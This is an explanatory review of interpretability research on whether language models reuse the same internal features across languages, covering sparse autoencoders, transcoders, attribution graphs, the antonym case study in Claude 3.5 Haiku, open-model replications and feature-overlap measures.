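# Features shared across languages in language models, and whether larger models share more of them

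## What features are and what it means to share them across languages

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. Most widely used models work in many languages. If an English speaker, a French speaker and a Chinese speaker each ask for the opposite of "small", all three will get a correct answer. The model may carry out the same computation for each language, with only the input and output wording changing, or it may carry out three computations that have nothing in common beyond the meaning of their results. Users can't tell which from the replies alone. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to describe a network's internal steps in terms people can follow, want to know which of these happens and whether the answer depends on the model.

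Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues point out in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) that if a model uses the same internal parts for several languages, an analysis or safety method developed in one language may carry over to the others. If the parts differ, the method or analysis may fail in those languages. The amount of sharing seems to depend on model size. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, shares more of its features across languages than a smaller model does. Judging that claim requires knowing what a feature is and what counts as sharing it.

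### Inside the model

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from the company Meta, the list has 2,048 entries. The list then passes through a stack of layers (16 in that model), and each layer updates it in two steps. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write these out in a form that simplifies to:

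x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Attention heads move information between positions in the text. When the next word is a verb, for instance, a head may bring over information about the subject. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, also called a feed-forward block, works on one position at a time. Both only add to a token's list of numbers, so at any point in the network the list equals the original numbers plus everything earlier blocks have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score for every possible next token. The numbers the network computes during a run are its activations.

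Each MLP block contains thousands of units, or neurons, and most of them do not stand for a single thing. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. A naive count of the neurons shared between English and Korean would include the one in this example because it is active on both, though nothing suggests that it picks out the same thing in each language.

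### Features and sparse autoencoders

To get around this, researchers look for directions instead of single neurons. A direction is a fixed pattern of amounts to add to the list's entries. From here on, "feature" means a direction in a model's activations, found by a sparse dictionary method, that tends to respond to one recognisable thing.

The most common such method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Brinkmann and colleagues give the equation, which written out term by term is:

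x = b + f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + ε(x)

Here x is the activation, b is constant across inputs, each v is the direction of one feature, each f(x) is the strength of that feature on this input, and ε(x) is the error, the part of x that the features fail to reproduce. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero on any one token.

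As an invented example, suppose a model's activations have only two entries and the dictionary holds three features: "plural" with direction (1, 0), "animal" with direction (0, 1) and "French" with direction (0.6, 0.8). Let b be (1, 0). On the English word "cats", the activation is (3.1, 2.9), and the SAE gives plural a strength of 2, animal 3 and French 0. The sum is (1, 0) + 2(1, 0) + 3(0, 1) = (3, 3), with an error of (0.1, −0.1). On the French word "chats", plural and animal have the same strengths and French has a strength of 1, so the sum is (3.6, 3.8). Three features fit into two entries because their directions need not all be at right angles to one another, which is a small case of superposition.

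In this example, plural and animal are shared features. A shared feature is active, or has a causal effect, for the same concept in two or more languages. A language-specific feature, such as "French", is active mainly in one. The term "language-agnostic" fits only features shared across all the languages in a study.

A person or another model later gives the feature a label, such as "plural", by examining the passages on which it is most active. How specific the features are also depends on the dictionary. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. They found none, and features became even more specific as the dictionary grew. So when an English text and its French translation activate different features, the language may not be the reason, because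 two English prompts with the same answer can also activate different features.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE takes an inventory at one place in the model, and it does not by itself reveal how one feature gives rise to another. A transcoder has nearly the same construction and a different target. It takes the input of an MLP block and learns to predict that block's output, again by way of a few active features:

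z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line computes the strength of every feature (ReLU replaces negative values with zero), and the second adds up the features' contributions to the output. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) presents, only as an initially tempting view, the idea that SAEs capture what a model represents and transcoders capture what it computes. The two kinds of features seem about equally interpretable. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 of each without knowing which were which, and found an interpretable pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features.

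Transcoders make connections between features easy to calculate. Every transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the residual stream. At a single token position, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the match (the dot product) between its decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction. If the strength is 3 and the match is 0.5, the earlier feature contributes 1.5.

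Anthropic's studies use a variant, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read from one layer and help reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Similar features often appear in several consecutive layers. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) explains that a CLT can represent them as one feature, whereas a set of ordinary transcoders would duplicate it. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

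Researchers can use a CLT to draw an attribution graph, which shows how features influenced one another and the output for one prompt. They run the model on the prompt, hold the attention patterns fixed, and replace the MLP blocks with CLT features. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs, and error nodes, which represent whatever the features fail to reproduce. Each edge represents a contribution of the kind just described.

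Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph by removing nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. For one prompt, a loose cut-off kept 236 nodes and the default kept 55. A feature missing from the French graph may therefore still have been active on the French prompt but had too little influence to pass the threshold.

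Attribution graphs also don't show why the model attended where it did, which is sometimes the most interesting part of the computation. And they describe the substitute network, which may not work the way the original does. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They use the graphs to form hypotheses, then test these on the original model by intervention, changing a feature or component during a run and observing the effect. Ablation removes the feature, and steering sets it to a chosen value.

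Recent work also complicates the case against neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features closely match a single neuron. These features account for roughly half of feature activity in late layers. Neurons mix meanings when weakly active, but their strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features. The remaining features are less stable. In one dictionary of 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close counterpart when the researchers trained the transcoder again from a different random start, and 7,600 of those were neuron-like. Any count of shared features therefore depends partly on the dictionary, so a comparison is more trustworthy when it holds across several dictionaries.

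### Four meanings of "shared"

Studies that report sharing across languages measure different things, so a result for one of the following senses of "sharing" does not settle whether features are shared in another sense.

Researchers give the model a text and its translation and check whether the same features are active on both. They usually measure overlap, which is the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. They compare this with the overlap between unrelated texts in the same two languages, because some features would be active on both texts whatever the texts were about.

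**The same feature is causally important.** A feature can be active with little effect on the model's output. Of 27 features that Lindsey and colleagues placed in the multilingual parts of their Claude 3.5 Haiku graphs, 20 were active in English, French and Chinese, but only 10 remained after pruning in all three languages.

*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap. The researchers searched Google's Gemma 2 for SAE features that trigger translation, in four settings that varied the languages of the instruction, the source and the target, including one setting with no English. Twenty-two features passed the selection in every setting. The researchers then doubled or removed each one and scored the resulting translations. Only one feature clearly improved them in all four settings when doubled and made them worse when removed. A repeat on Gemma 3 also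 ended with 22 candidates and one clear success, but the contrast was less sharp because several other features changed quality in the expected direction in every setting, by smaller amounts.

**The model uses the same attention head in different languages.** This kind of sharing is measured by comparing components of the model, which doesn't require a dictionary. Gidi and colleagues use activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run into another to see whether it changes the answer. They take two prompts that differ in the subject, say "I" and "she", and copy the output of one head from the second run into the first. If the verb form that goes with "she" becomes more likely, that head carries information about agreement. They repeat this for every head to map the model for each language, then compare the maps across 29 languages. A match shows that the same heads carry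 information about agreement. Because one head can carry many features, it may still pass on different features in different languages, so they also check whether the heads attend to the same parts of the prompt.

**The activations lie in the same region.** Sharing in this sense means that a sentence and its translation produce similar lists of numbers overall. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations in four model families. Matching pairs had more similar activations than non-matching ones, most clearly in the middle layers.

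*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict this, though both findings can be true. Martins and Dunn ran parallel Portuguese, Spanish and French sentences through Llama 3.2 1B and found that about 98 to 99% of sentences lay closest to the average for their own language at the start, middle and end of the model. In the invented example above, "chats" differs from "cats" by the French direction. If every French sentence shifts by roughly that amount, French sentences will cluster together, but each will still be nearer to its own English translation than to an unrelated English sentence.

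Closeness is also weak evidence of how a model uses its features. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that similar geometry across languages does not imply that one language's features can replace another's.

### The expected three stages

Most researchers expect sharing to vary with depth. Early layers are usually thought to process the input's particular words and script, middle layers to represent meaning in a form shared by several languages, and late layers to turn the result into words of the right language. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that reads French into shared features and writes German from them needs no machinery specific to that pair. Its translation score for any pair should then be predictable from how well it reads the source language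 and writes the target language. In Llama-3.1-8B, one number for each source language and one for each target language accounted for 93% of the variation in translation scores. This fits the usual picture, but a correlation of this kind cannot show which layers do the reading and writing.

Feature counts give more direct evidence about which layers share the most across languages. Lindsey and colleagues found the most overlap in the middle layers of the models they compared. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) measured how evenly each feature's activity is spread over five languages. In Llama 3.2 1B and in their own 12-layer models, the activity became more evenly spread towards the middle layers and less so after them. A 4-layer model didn't show this pattern, so it may appear only in models with enough layers.

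Llama 3.2 1B is also the model in which Martins and Dunn could recover the input language at every layer. The most likely way to reconcile this with shared features is that blocks only add to the residual stream, so traces of the input language persist unless a later block cancels them, whereas CLT features describe what each MLP block newly contributes. On this explanation, much of the new computation in the middle stage is common to several languages, while the residual stream still carries information about which language the input is in.

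### History: shared neurons before 2025

By 2022 it was already known that multilingual models reuse some neurons across languages. Much of the evidence came from mBERT and XLM-R, older models that fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) studied 43 languages and 14 morphosyntactic concepts, which are grammatical categories that word forms mark, such as number, gender or tense. For each concept and language they trained a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read a property from a model's activations, and picked out the 50 most informative neurons. On average, two languages shared about 20% of these neurons, and languages with more similar structures shared more. A probe can find information that the model never uses, but *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*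 (2022) tested which neurons affect grammatical agreement. These neurons overlapped between languages well beyond chance in XGLM, a model that predicts the next word, but rarely did so in mBERT. Even in XGLM, they overlapped far less between languages than between sentence structures within one language. Stańczak and colleagues also found that the large version of XLM-R generally shared fewer neurons across languages than the base version, although significant overlap became more common for number and part of speech. They conjectured that a small model has to reuse neurons across languages, while a large one has room for separate neurons for each. Lindsey and colleagues later reported the reverse for features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

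## A traced example in English, French and Chinese

The neuron studies of 2022 counted the parts of a model that two languages share, but counting them does not show what they do or how they work together. Attribution graphs can show at least some of this. Lindsey and colleagues drew them for one short sentence that Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete in three languages. The English version is *The opposite of "small" is "* and the French is *Le contraire de "petit" est "*. The Chinese version has the same meaning and uses the character 小 for "small".

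Each prompt stops just after an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to be the answer, which is "big" or "large" in English, "grand" in French and 大 in Chinese. The three languages' words for "small" share no letters or characters, so a feature that is active on all three must be responding to something other than spelling.

### From "small" to "large"

Lindsey and colleagues divide the computation into an operand (the word "small"), an operation (finding the opposite) and the language of the answer.

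Features in the early layers become active at the token for "small", which supplies the operand. Many seem to respond only to the word itself. Others respond to the size-related part of its meaning, and these influence the answer most.

The model gets the operation, finding an antonym, from the word "opposite". The French word "contraire" reaches the model as several tokens, which it combines into features for the general idea of opposites. These features are active in many languages. A group of antonym features in the middle layers then becomes active at the final token, the opening quotation mark. In other texts, these antonym features are active just before the model predicts the opposite of a recent adjective.

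Next, features for "large" become active. They include "say large" features, named for their main effect of making words meaning "large" more likely as the next token. The French graph also contains a "predict size" group with a weaker effect, which the researchers leave out of their simplified diagrams.

Other features represent the language of the prompt. In the first few layers, at the final token, some features respond to an opening quotation mark in French or Chinese text, and others to the beginning of a document in a given language. The quotation mark looks the same in the English and French prompts, so a feature for a French quotation mark has to depend on the words before the mark. These language features activate output features for the right language. In the French prompt, those output features combine with the "say large" features to produce "grand" instead of "big".

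The operand, operation and "large" groups are largely the same in all three graphs. The language features differ between graphs, but they have the same position and an equivalent function in each circuit.

### Why 20 shared features become 10

To support the claim that the central groups are multilingual, Lindsey and colleagues looked at other passages that activate the groups' features and found many languages among them. The count mentioned earlier comes from these groups. Of their 27 features, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) remained in all three pruned graphs.

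The numbers differ because pruning selects features by their influence on the answer, which depends partly on which later features are active and where the attention heads attend. A feature can therefore be equally strong in English and Chinese but influence the answer only in English. The "say large" features may be an example, since they often act directly on English output words, whereas French and Chinese answers depend more on additional features for saying a word in those languages.

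The count after pruning is also strict, because a feature has to pass the cut-off in all three graphs. If each feature had a 70% chance of surviving in any one graph, independently of the other two, only about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) would survive in all three. So even with a figure of 37% for all three graphs, any two of them could have much more in common.

The researcher also chooses the importance cut-off. *The Parliament in the Model* reports repeated circuit tracing on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, under many settings that varied the attribution method, the examples and the cut-off. About 40 times as many connections appeared in at least one setting as appeared in more than half of them. This ratio can't be applied to the 27 features, because it concerns connections and is likely to grow as more settings are added. But it suggests that whether a feature appears in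 a pruned graph may depend on the settings used.

The 74% and 37% figures are fractions of a set of features that the researchers had already judged to be multilingual. That set excludes the language-specific features in the same graphs, so the figures don't estimate how much of the model is shared. The counts could also be too low, because dictionary features can be so specific that the French and Chinese prompts activate different features with the same function. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues regard the generalisation they find between prompts as a lower bound.

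### Changing one part at a time

If the operand, operation and language are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the other two. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on the original model for each part, using features they had found on a different prompt.

To switch the operation from antonym to synonym, the researchers first traced the English prompt *A synonym of "small" is "* and found a group of synonym features at the same depth as the antonym features. On each of the three original prompts, they then pushed the antonym features below zero and added the synonym features. The model produced a synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt. The synonym features came from English text, so they probably wouldn't work in French and Chinese if those languages had their own separate machinery for relations between words. This is good evidence that the three languages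 share the operation in a causal sense, which is a stronger finding than the features being active in all three.

The answer changed only when the synonym features reached about four times their strength on the synonym prompt, a threshold that was fairly similar in all three languages. The researchers set them to six times that strength. The features may have been insufficient at natural strength because the prompt still contains the word "opposite", which the model may also use in ways the chosen features do not cover. An activation several times its usual size may also put the model in a state it never reaches on ordinary text. Disruption alone would be unlikely to produce a correct synonym in three languages, though, so the edit does seem to act on the right part of the computation. It is weaker evidence of how much these particular features contribute when the model runs normally.

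The researchers also changed the operand, the word whose opposite the model has to give. They identified the features for heat by replacing "small" with "hot" in the English prompt. They then returned to the original English, French and Chinese prompts and substituted these features for the size features at the token for "small", "petit" or 小. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in each prompt's language. This shows that the later steps can use an operand taken from English in a French or Chinese sentence, and that the antonym features are not specific to "small" and "large".

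**One language to another.** The researchers removed the early features that track the prompt's language and substituted the corresponding features from another language. The model still gave the opposite of "small", but in the new language. This shows that the model can select the output language separately from the meaning. On its own, this edit is weaker evidence for shared concepts than the other two, because a model that worked everything out in one language and translated at the end could behave the same way. The "hot" and synonym edits don't fully rule out that possibility either, since both sets of features came from English prompts.

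The researchers also measured how each edit affected other features, but some of those measurements provide little evidence. After the synonym edit, for example, the "say large" features weakened and the features upstream of the edit stayed the same. The upstream features could not have changed, because information in the model only flows forward through the layers. The method also holds activations at their edited values up to a chosen layer, and before that layer the effects necessarily match the graph's direct predictions. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on the model's actual answers, which don't have this problem.

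### The step that works through attention

The graphs connect "small" features to "large" features, but they do not explain the most important step, which is why "small" led to "large" on this prompt when it might have led to "tiny" on another. The antonym features should be the reason, but they seem to act mainly by changing where attention heads attend, which the method holds fixed. Lindsey and colleagues drew the link from the antonym features as a dotted line and described it as a kind of counterexample to their approach.

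Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, returned to the French prompt with a method for this missing step. An attention head gives every pair of positions a score, and a higher score means that more information will pass between them. One position is the query, where the head is gathering information, and the other is the key, where the information might come from. Leaving aside some details, the score is:

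score = x_query · (W x_key)

W is a fixed table of numbers that the head has learned, and each x is the activation at that position. An SAE can rewrite both activations as sums of features. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

contribution of a pair = (strength of query feature) × (strength of key feature) × (match between them under W)

For example, if an "opposite" feature has strength 2 at the query, an "adjective" feature has strength 3 at the key, and their match is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the attention score. Ranking the pairs by size shows which ones contributed most to where the head attended. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph.

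Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carries the step from "small" to "large". When they inhibited the "opposite" features on the query side, the model became much less likely to answer with a word for "large" and began to predict "petit" itself and related words, such as "peu" and "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect. This supports the dotted line. The "opposite" features at the end of the prompt help to direct these heads, and without them the model falls back on the meaning of the word it was given.

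The LessWrong post *antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models* provides independent evidence that heads of this kind exist. It uses a chosen set of words to examine what heads do to the information they move. In models of various sizes and architectures, it identifies heads that turn "hot" into "cold", "true" into "false" and "north" into "south".

The new method replaces the CLT with SAEs at every layer, so connections that pass through MLP blocks are no longer simple products of the kind described earlier and may hold only for the prompt in question. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a head attends to a position, because positions compete for attention, and explaining why a head ignored the other positions still takes manual inspection. The most important limitation for sharing across languages is that the published test used the French prompt. It doesn't establish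 that the same heads do this work in English and Chinese, although the shared antonym features make that plausible.

### How much one example can show

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs. The antonym study shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can answer a question in three languages with mostly the same central features, but not how often the model does so. The researchers report seeing the same pattern in other examples, including three simple prompts whose translations had no tokens in common. They also warn that their published cases are a biased sample, because they chose examples on which the method worked.

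The prompt is an easy case because "small" and "large" are common words with close equivalents in all three languages, and the answer is a single word. The results might differ for a sentence that depends on an idiom, or on a distinction that French marks and Chinese does not.

The circuit also looks simple partly because the researchers simplified it. The raw graph consists of individual features, and the researchers read through these and grouped similar ones under labels such as "antonym" and "say large". Someone else might group them differently. To reduce the risk of fitting the groups to the results, the researchers fixed both groups and labels before they measured the effects of the edits. Even so, a label may describe only part of what a feature represents. In their study of US state capitals, for instance, one feature responds to law and government in Texas, but only the Texas part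 matters on that prompt. A feature in the "small" group could likewise have other aspects that matter in one language and not another.

There are few examples partly because grouping features takes time. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the research, understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words takes a person a few hours, and even then the method captures only a fraction of the computation.

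A more basic limit is that every graph describes a single prompt. In a joint post on circuit research from August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations compare the graphs to execution traces. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it can't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Likewise, the antonym graphs don't give a general account of how the model finds opposites. The "hot" edit extends the evidence to a second word.

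The joint post also warns that transcoders can break up structures in the model's activations. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, whereas the graphs for addition contain separate features for particular combinations of digits. If size words lie along a scale from tiny to huge, a transcoder might similarly divide that scale into separate "small" and "large" features. The graph could then appear to show one concept triggering another when the model is moving along one shared scale. That would change the account of the mechanism, but not the finding that English features work in French and Chinese.

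### Repetitions on open models

Anthropic has not released Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on that model, but they can try it on models with public weights. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a free tool that draws attribution graphs and runs interventions. It also works through Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, where users had made more than 7,000 graphs by August 2025.

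The joint post by Lindsey and colleagues includes the closest match to the original, a graph of Google's Gemma 2 2B for the same French prompt. Lindsey and colleagues report that the open repetitions as a whole reproduced many of the original findings and generally gave sensible graphs, with some parts missing or impossible to interpret. In many cases, error nodes were so common that the researchers couldn't trace the important circuits. A graph for French alone also can't establish that English and Chinese use the same features.

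Some individual features in Gemma 2 2B may be shared across languages. On Neuronpedia, the output words that one SAE feature in the middle of the model promotes most include "contrary", "opposite", "contrario", the French "contraire" and the German "Gegenteil". For a feature from an earlier layer, the list includes "opposite" with a score of 3.04, "Gegenteil" with 1.48 and the Chinese 相反 with 1.31, along with part of a Russian word for "opposite". These scores describe the effect a feature's direction would have if it acted directly on the output. They do not show which texts activate the feature. A feature that is active only on English text could still have a multilingual list if the model gives words of similar meaning similar output directions.

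Hanna and colleagues tested whether language is separate from meaning in Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model the Spanish prompt *Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al* ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). The graph contained one group of features for basketball and another for Spanish. They set the Spanish features to minus two times their original values at every position after the start marker, and the model's continuation changed from "baloncesto en la NBA" to "basket for the Boston Celtics". The edit changed the language but kept the topic, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

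Lindsey and colleagues replaced one language's features with another's, while Hanna and colleagues only suppressed features. Hanna and colleagues' published graph labels the language group "Spanish / non-English text", so suppressing it may have removed a general signal against English, which would explain why the model switched to English in particular. All 13 features in the group are in the last nine of Gemma's 26 layers, whereas the language features that Lindsey and colleagues edited are in the first few layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Gemma edit therefore probably affects the choice of output words, after the model has worked out most of the meaning. It is good evidence that language and topic are separable at that late stage, but it does not test whether an English basketball feature would work in a Spanish sentence.

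Open models also need strong edits, like the sixfold setting used on Claude 3.5 Haiku in the antonym experiment, even for questions that aren't about language. In an English-only test, Hanna and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. To change the answer from Austin to Sacramento, they multiplied the Texas features by minus four and set the California features to ten times their original values.

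Draye and colleagues also graphed the same antonym task in GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, using the prompt *The opposite of "large" is*. Their graph has a replacement score of 0.77, where 1 would mean that every path from the prompt to the answer runs through features rather than error nodes. The example is only in English, so it bears on whether the tools can handle antonyms at all, not on whether languages share features.

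The three-language experiment can now be repeated on larger models. The package page of a version of *circuit-tracer* lists public transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters and for OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. Anyone who repeats the experiment with them will need to check which texts the transcoders were trained on. Draye and colleagues trained their CLT for Llama 3.2 1B on OpenWebText, which is mostly English web pages. A CLT trained on such text may have no features for things the model does only in French or Chinese. Those would end up in the error nodes, and most of the remaining features in a French graph would be ones that also occur in English, which would make sharing look more common than it is. Harrasse and colleagues avoided this by training their CLTs on a balanced mixture of languages. Their multilingual circuits, which include a case study on Llama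 3.2 1B, still depend on clusters of features that they put together by hand and then checked by intervention.

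## Counting the features that translated texts share

Because each attribution graph covers a single prompt, Lindsey and colleagues ran a simpler test to estimate how often a model reuses features across languages. They collected paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which CLT features were active anywhere in each version. If a paragraph and its translation activate the same features, and unrelated paragraphs don't, the model probably represents the content in a form common to both languages.

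### From two lists of features to one number

The researchers calculated the overlap between the lists separately for each paragraph, pair of languages and layer. The overlap is the number of features active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one.

In an invented example, an English paragraph activates 400 features at some layer, its French translation activates 360, and 220 are active in both. Adding 400 and 360 counts those 220 twice, so the number active in at least one text is 400 + 360 − 220 = 540. The overlap is 220/540 = 0.41. An unrelated French paragraph also activates 360 features but shares only 90 with the English one, so the baseline overlap is 90/670 = 0.13. Those 90 features might respond to commas, to dates or to the style of encyclopedia articles.

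In the example, 55% of the English features are also active in French and 61% of the French features are also active in English, but the overlap is only 0.41. It is lower than either percentage because the denominator includes the unmatched features from both texts. When both texts activate the same number of features and a fraction s of each text's features is shared, the overlap is s/(2 − s), so an overlap of 0.5 means that two thirds of each text's features are shared. A difference in the number of active features also limits the overlap. If the French text activated only 200 features and the English text activated those plus 200 more, the overlap would be 0.5 even though all the French features were shared.

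The baseline can be subtracted from the overlap or divided into it. Neither is the single right method, and the two can rank layers differently. In the example, the translated pair's overlap is 0.28 above the baseline, or about 3 times as large. Another layer with an overlap of 0.20 and a baseline of 0.05 would be only 0.15 above its baseline, but 4 times as large. It is therefore safest to look at both the overlap and the baseline.

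Lindsey and colleagues found that the first and last layers were highly language-specific, while the middle layers had high overlap. Overlap in the middle layers was also high between English and Chinese and between French and Chinese, although neither pair shares an alphabet. Claude 3.5 Haiku's advantage over a smaller model was most notable for these two pairs.

The pairs with Chinese are more convincing because the baseline, which compares unrelated paragraphs, doesn't account for the names and numbers that a translation shares with its original. If an English paragraph mentions Einstein, so does the French version, and a feature that responds to the spelling "Einstein" will be active in both. In Chinese the name is written in different characters, although numerals may still match.

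The test also doesn't account for where in the paragraph a feature is active, or how strongly. A feature for negation could be active in the first sentence of the English text and the last sentence of the French one and still count as shared. So a high overlap shows that the two versions activate mostly the same features, but not that the model processes corresponding words in the same way.

### Separating script, wording and language

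Translation changes a text's language and wording, and often its script. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, separated these changes using Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A fixed rule converts one script into the other, so a sentence can appear in both scripts with the same words and grammar.

Karne took 300 sentences of news, educational and travel writing from FLORES+, a collection of professional translations. Each sentence appeared in English, in Russian and in both forms of Serbian. Each version also had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence within three words of its length. Claude wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked them, correcting 4% of the English, 9% of the Russian and 29% of the Serbian.

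Karne used Gemma-3-27B, with an SAE of 16,384 features at each of its 62 layers. Unlike Lindsey and colleagues, Karne counted only the features active at the final token, when the model has processed the whole sentence. The figures below are averages over all layers.

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin letters | 0.73 |
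| Wording | English sentence and its English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| Meaning as well | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

The last two rows are the main evidence for shared features. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase have almost nothing in common except their meaning, yet their features overlap three times as much as those of unrelated sentences. At one middle layer, a sentence activated about 22 features on average. If two sentences each activate 22 features, an overlap of 0.39 means they share 12 or 13, and an overlap of 0.13 means they share about 5.

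Rewording a sentence within English lowers the overlap to 0.63, so a perfect score is not a realistic target for a translation. The English–Russian figure of 0.39 is about halfway between 0.13 and 0.63. This comparison is only a rough guide, because unrelated sentences within English would probably overlap by more than 0.13. The figure of 0.50 for a change of language may also be unusually high, since Serbian and Russian are closely related. Comparing English with Serbian in the Latin script would be a harder test.

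The overlap also changes with depth, in a different way for each comparison. Between English sentences and Russian paraphrases, it drops in the first layer or two, climbs to a peak of 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declines, which broadly matches the profile for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Between English paraphrases, it stays roughly flat. Between Serbian and Russian, it is already high in the early layers and declines through the second half of the model. This high early overlap seems to differ from the language-specific early layers that Lindsey and colleagues found, but the choice of token may explain it. Most written sentences end in a full stop, which is the same character in Serbian and Russian, so the early layers contain little information at that position that distinguishes the two languages.

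### Other ways to measure sharing

Some studies start from the features themselves and do not need translated pairs. The measure of evenness behind the layer profile that Harrasse and colleagues found in Llama 3.2 1B is called entropy. They took passages of 16 tokens in five languages and counted, for each feature, the passages in each language where it was active at least once. Dividing each count by the total gives five proportions, p₁ to p₅, and the score is:

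score = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₅ ln p₅) ÷ ln 5

A feature active only in French scores 0, and one active equally often in all five languages scores 1. Scores in between are harder to interpret. A feature split equally between English and French scores 0.43. One with 80% of its activity in English and 5% in each of the other four languages scores 0.48, although most people would call it an English feature. A feature can also score high without representing a shared meaning. For example, a feature for commas could score close to 1.

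The score also depends on which passages are used to calculate it. Harrasse and colleagues calculated it once from the 100 passages that activate a feature most strongly and once from a large general sample. The top-100 scores were lower throughout, and the gap was largest in the earliest layers. Many features in those layers respond mainly to a single token but sometimes activate on unrelated tokens. In a general sample, those stray activations make a feature look more multilingual than it is. The researchers therefore used the top-100 scores for their main results.

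Another approach is to compare only the features that matter most for a particular task. For each language and grammatical concept, Brinkmann and colleagues ranked features by their estimated effect on a probe's answer, kept the top 32, and calculated the overlap between languages. The overlap reached 50% for some concepts, meaning that two languages shared about 21 of their 32 features.

Chance is too low a baseline for this measure, because two random sets of 32 features from a dictionary of 20,000 would share only 0.05 of a feature on average. Brinkmann and colleagues provide a stricter baseline by comparing different grammatical values, such as masculine gender and singular number. On average, these shared 13.9% of their multilingual features, though masculine and singular shared 40.6%, probably because many words mark both at once.

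A few features accounted for most of the effect and many others had little influence, so fixing the number at 32 brings some minor features into the lists. If those differ between languages, the overlap will understate how many of the important features are shared. The overlap can also overstate how abstract the shared features are. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) looked for features with a large effect on verb agreement in BLOOM, an open multilingual model. Most of the overlap between Hindi and other languages came from features that detect punctuation or parentheses.

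Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) report the smallest figure for shared features in this literature, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. They searched about 2 million SAE features in Llama 3.2 1B, using text in 15 languages, and identified 503 as shared and 540 as specific to one language. Because of how their method, SAE-LAPE, selects features, these counts do not mean that only about one feature in 4,000 is shared.

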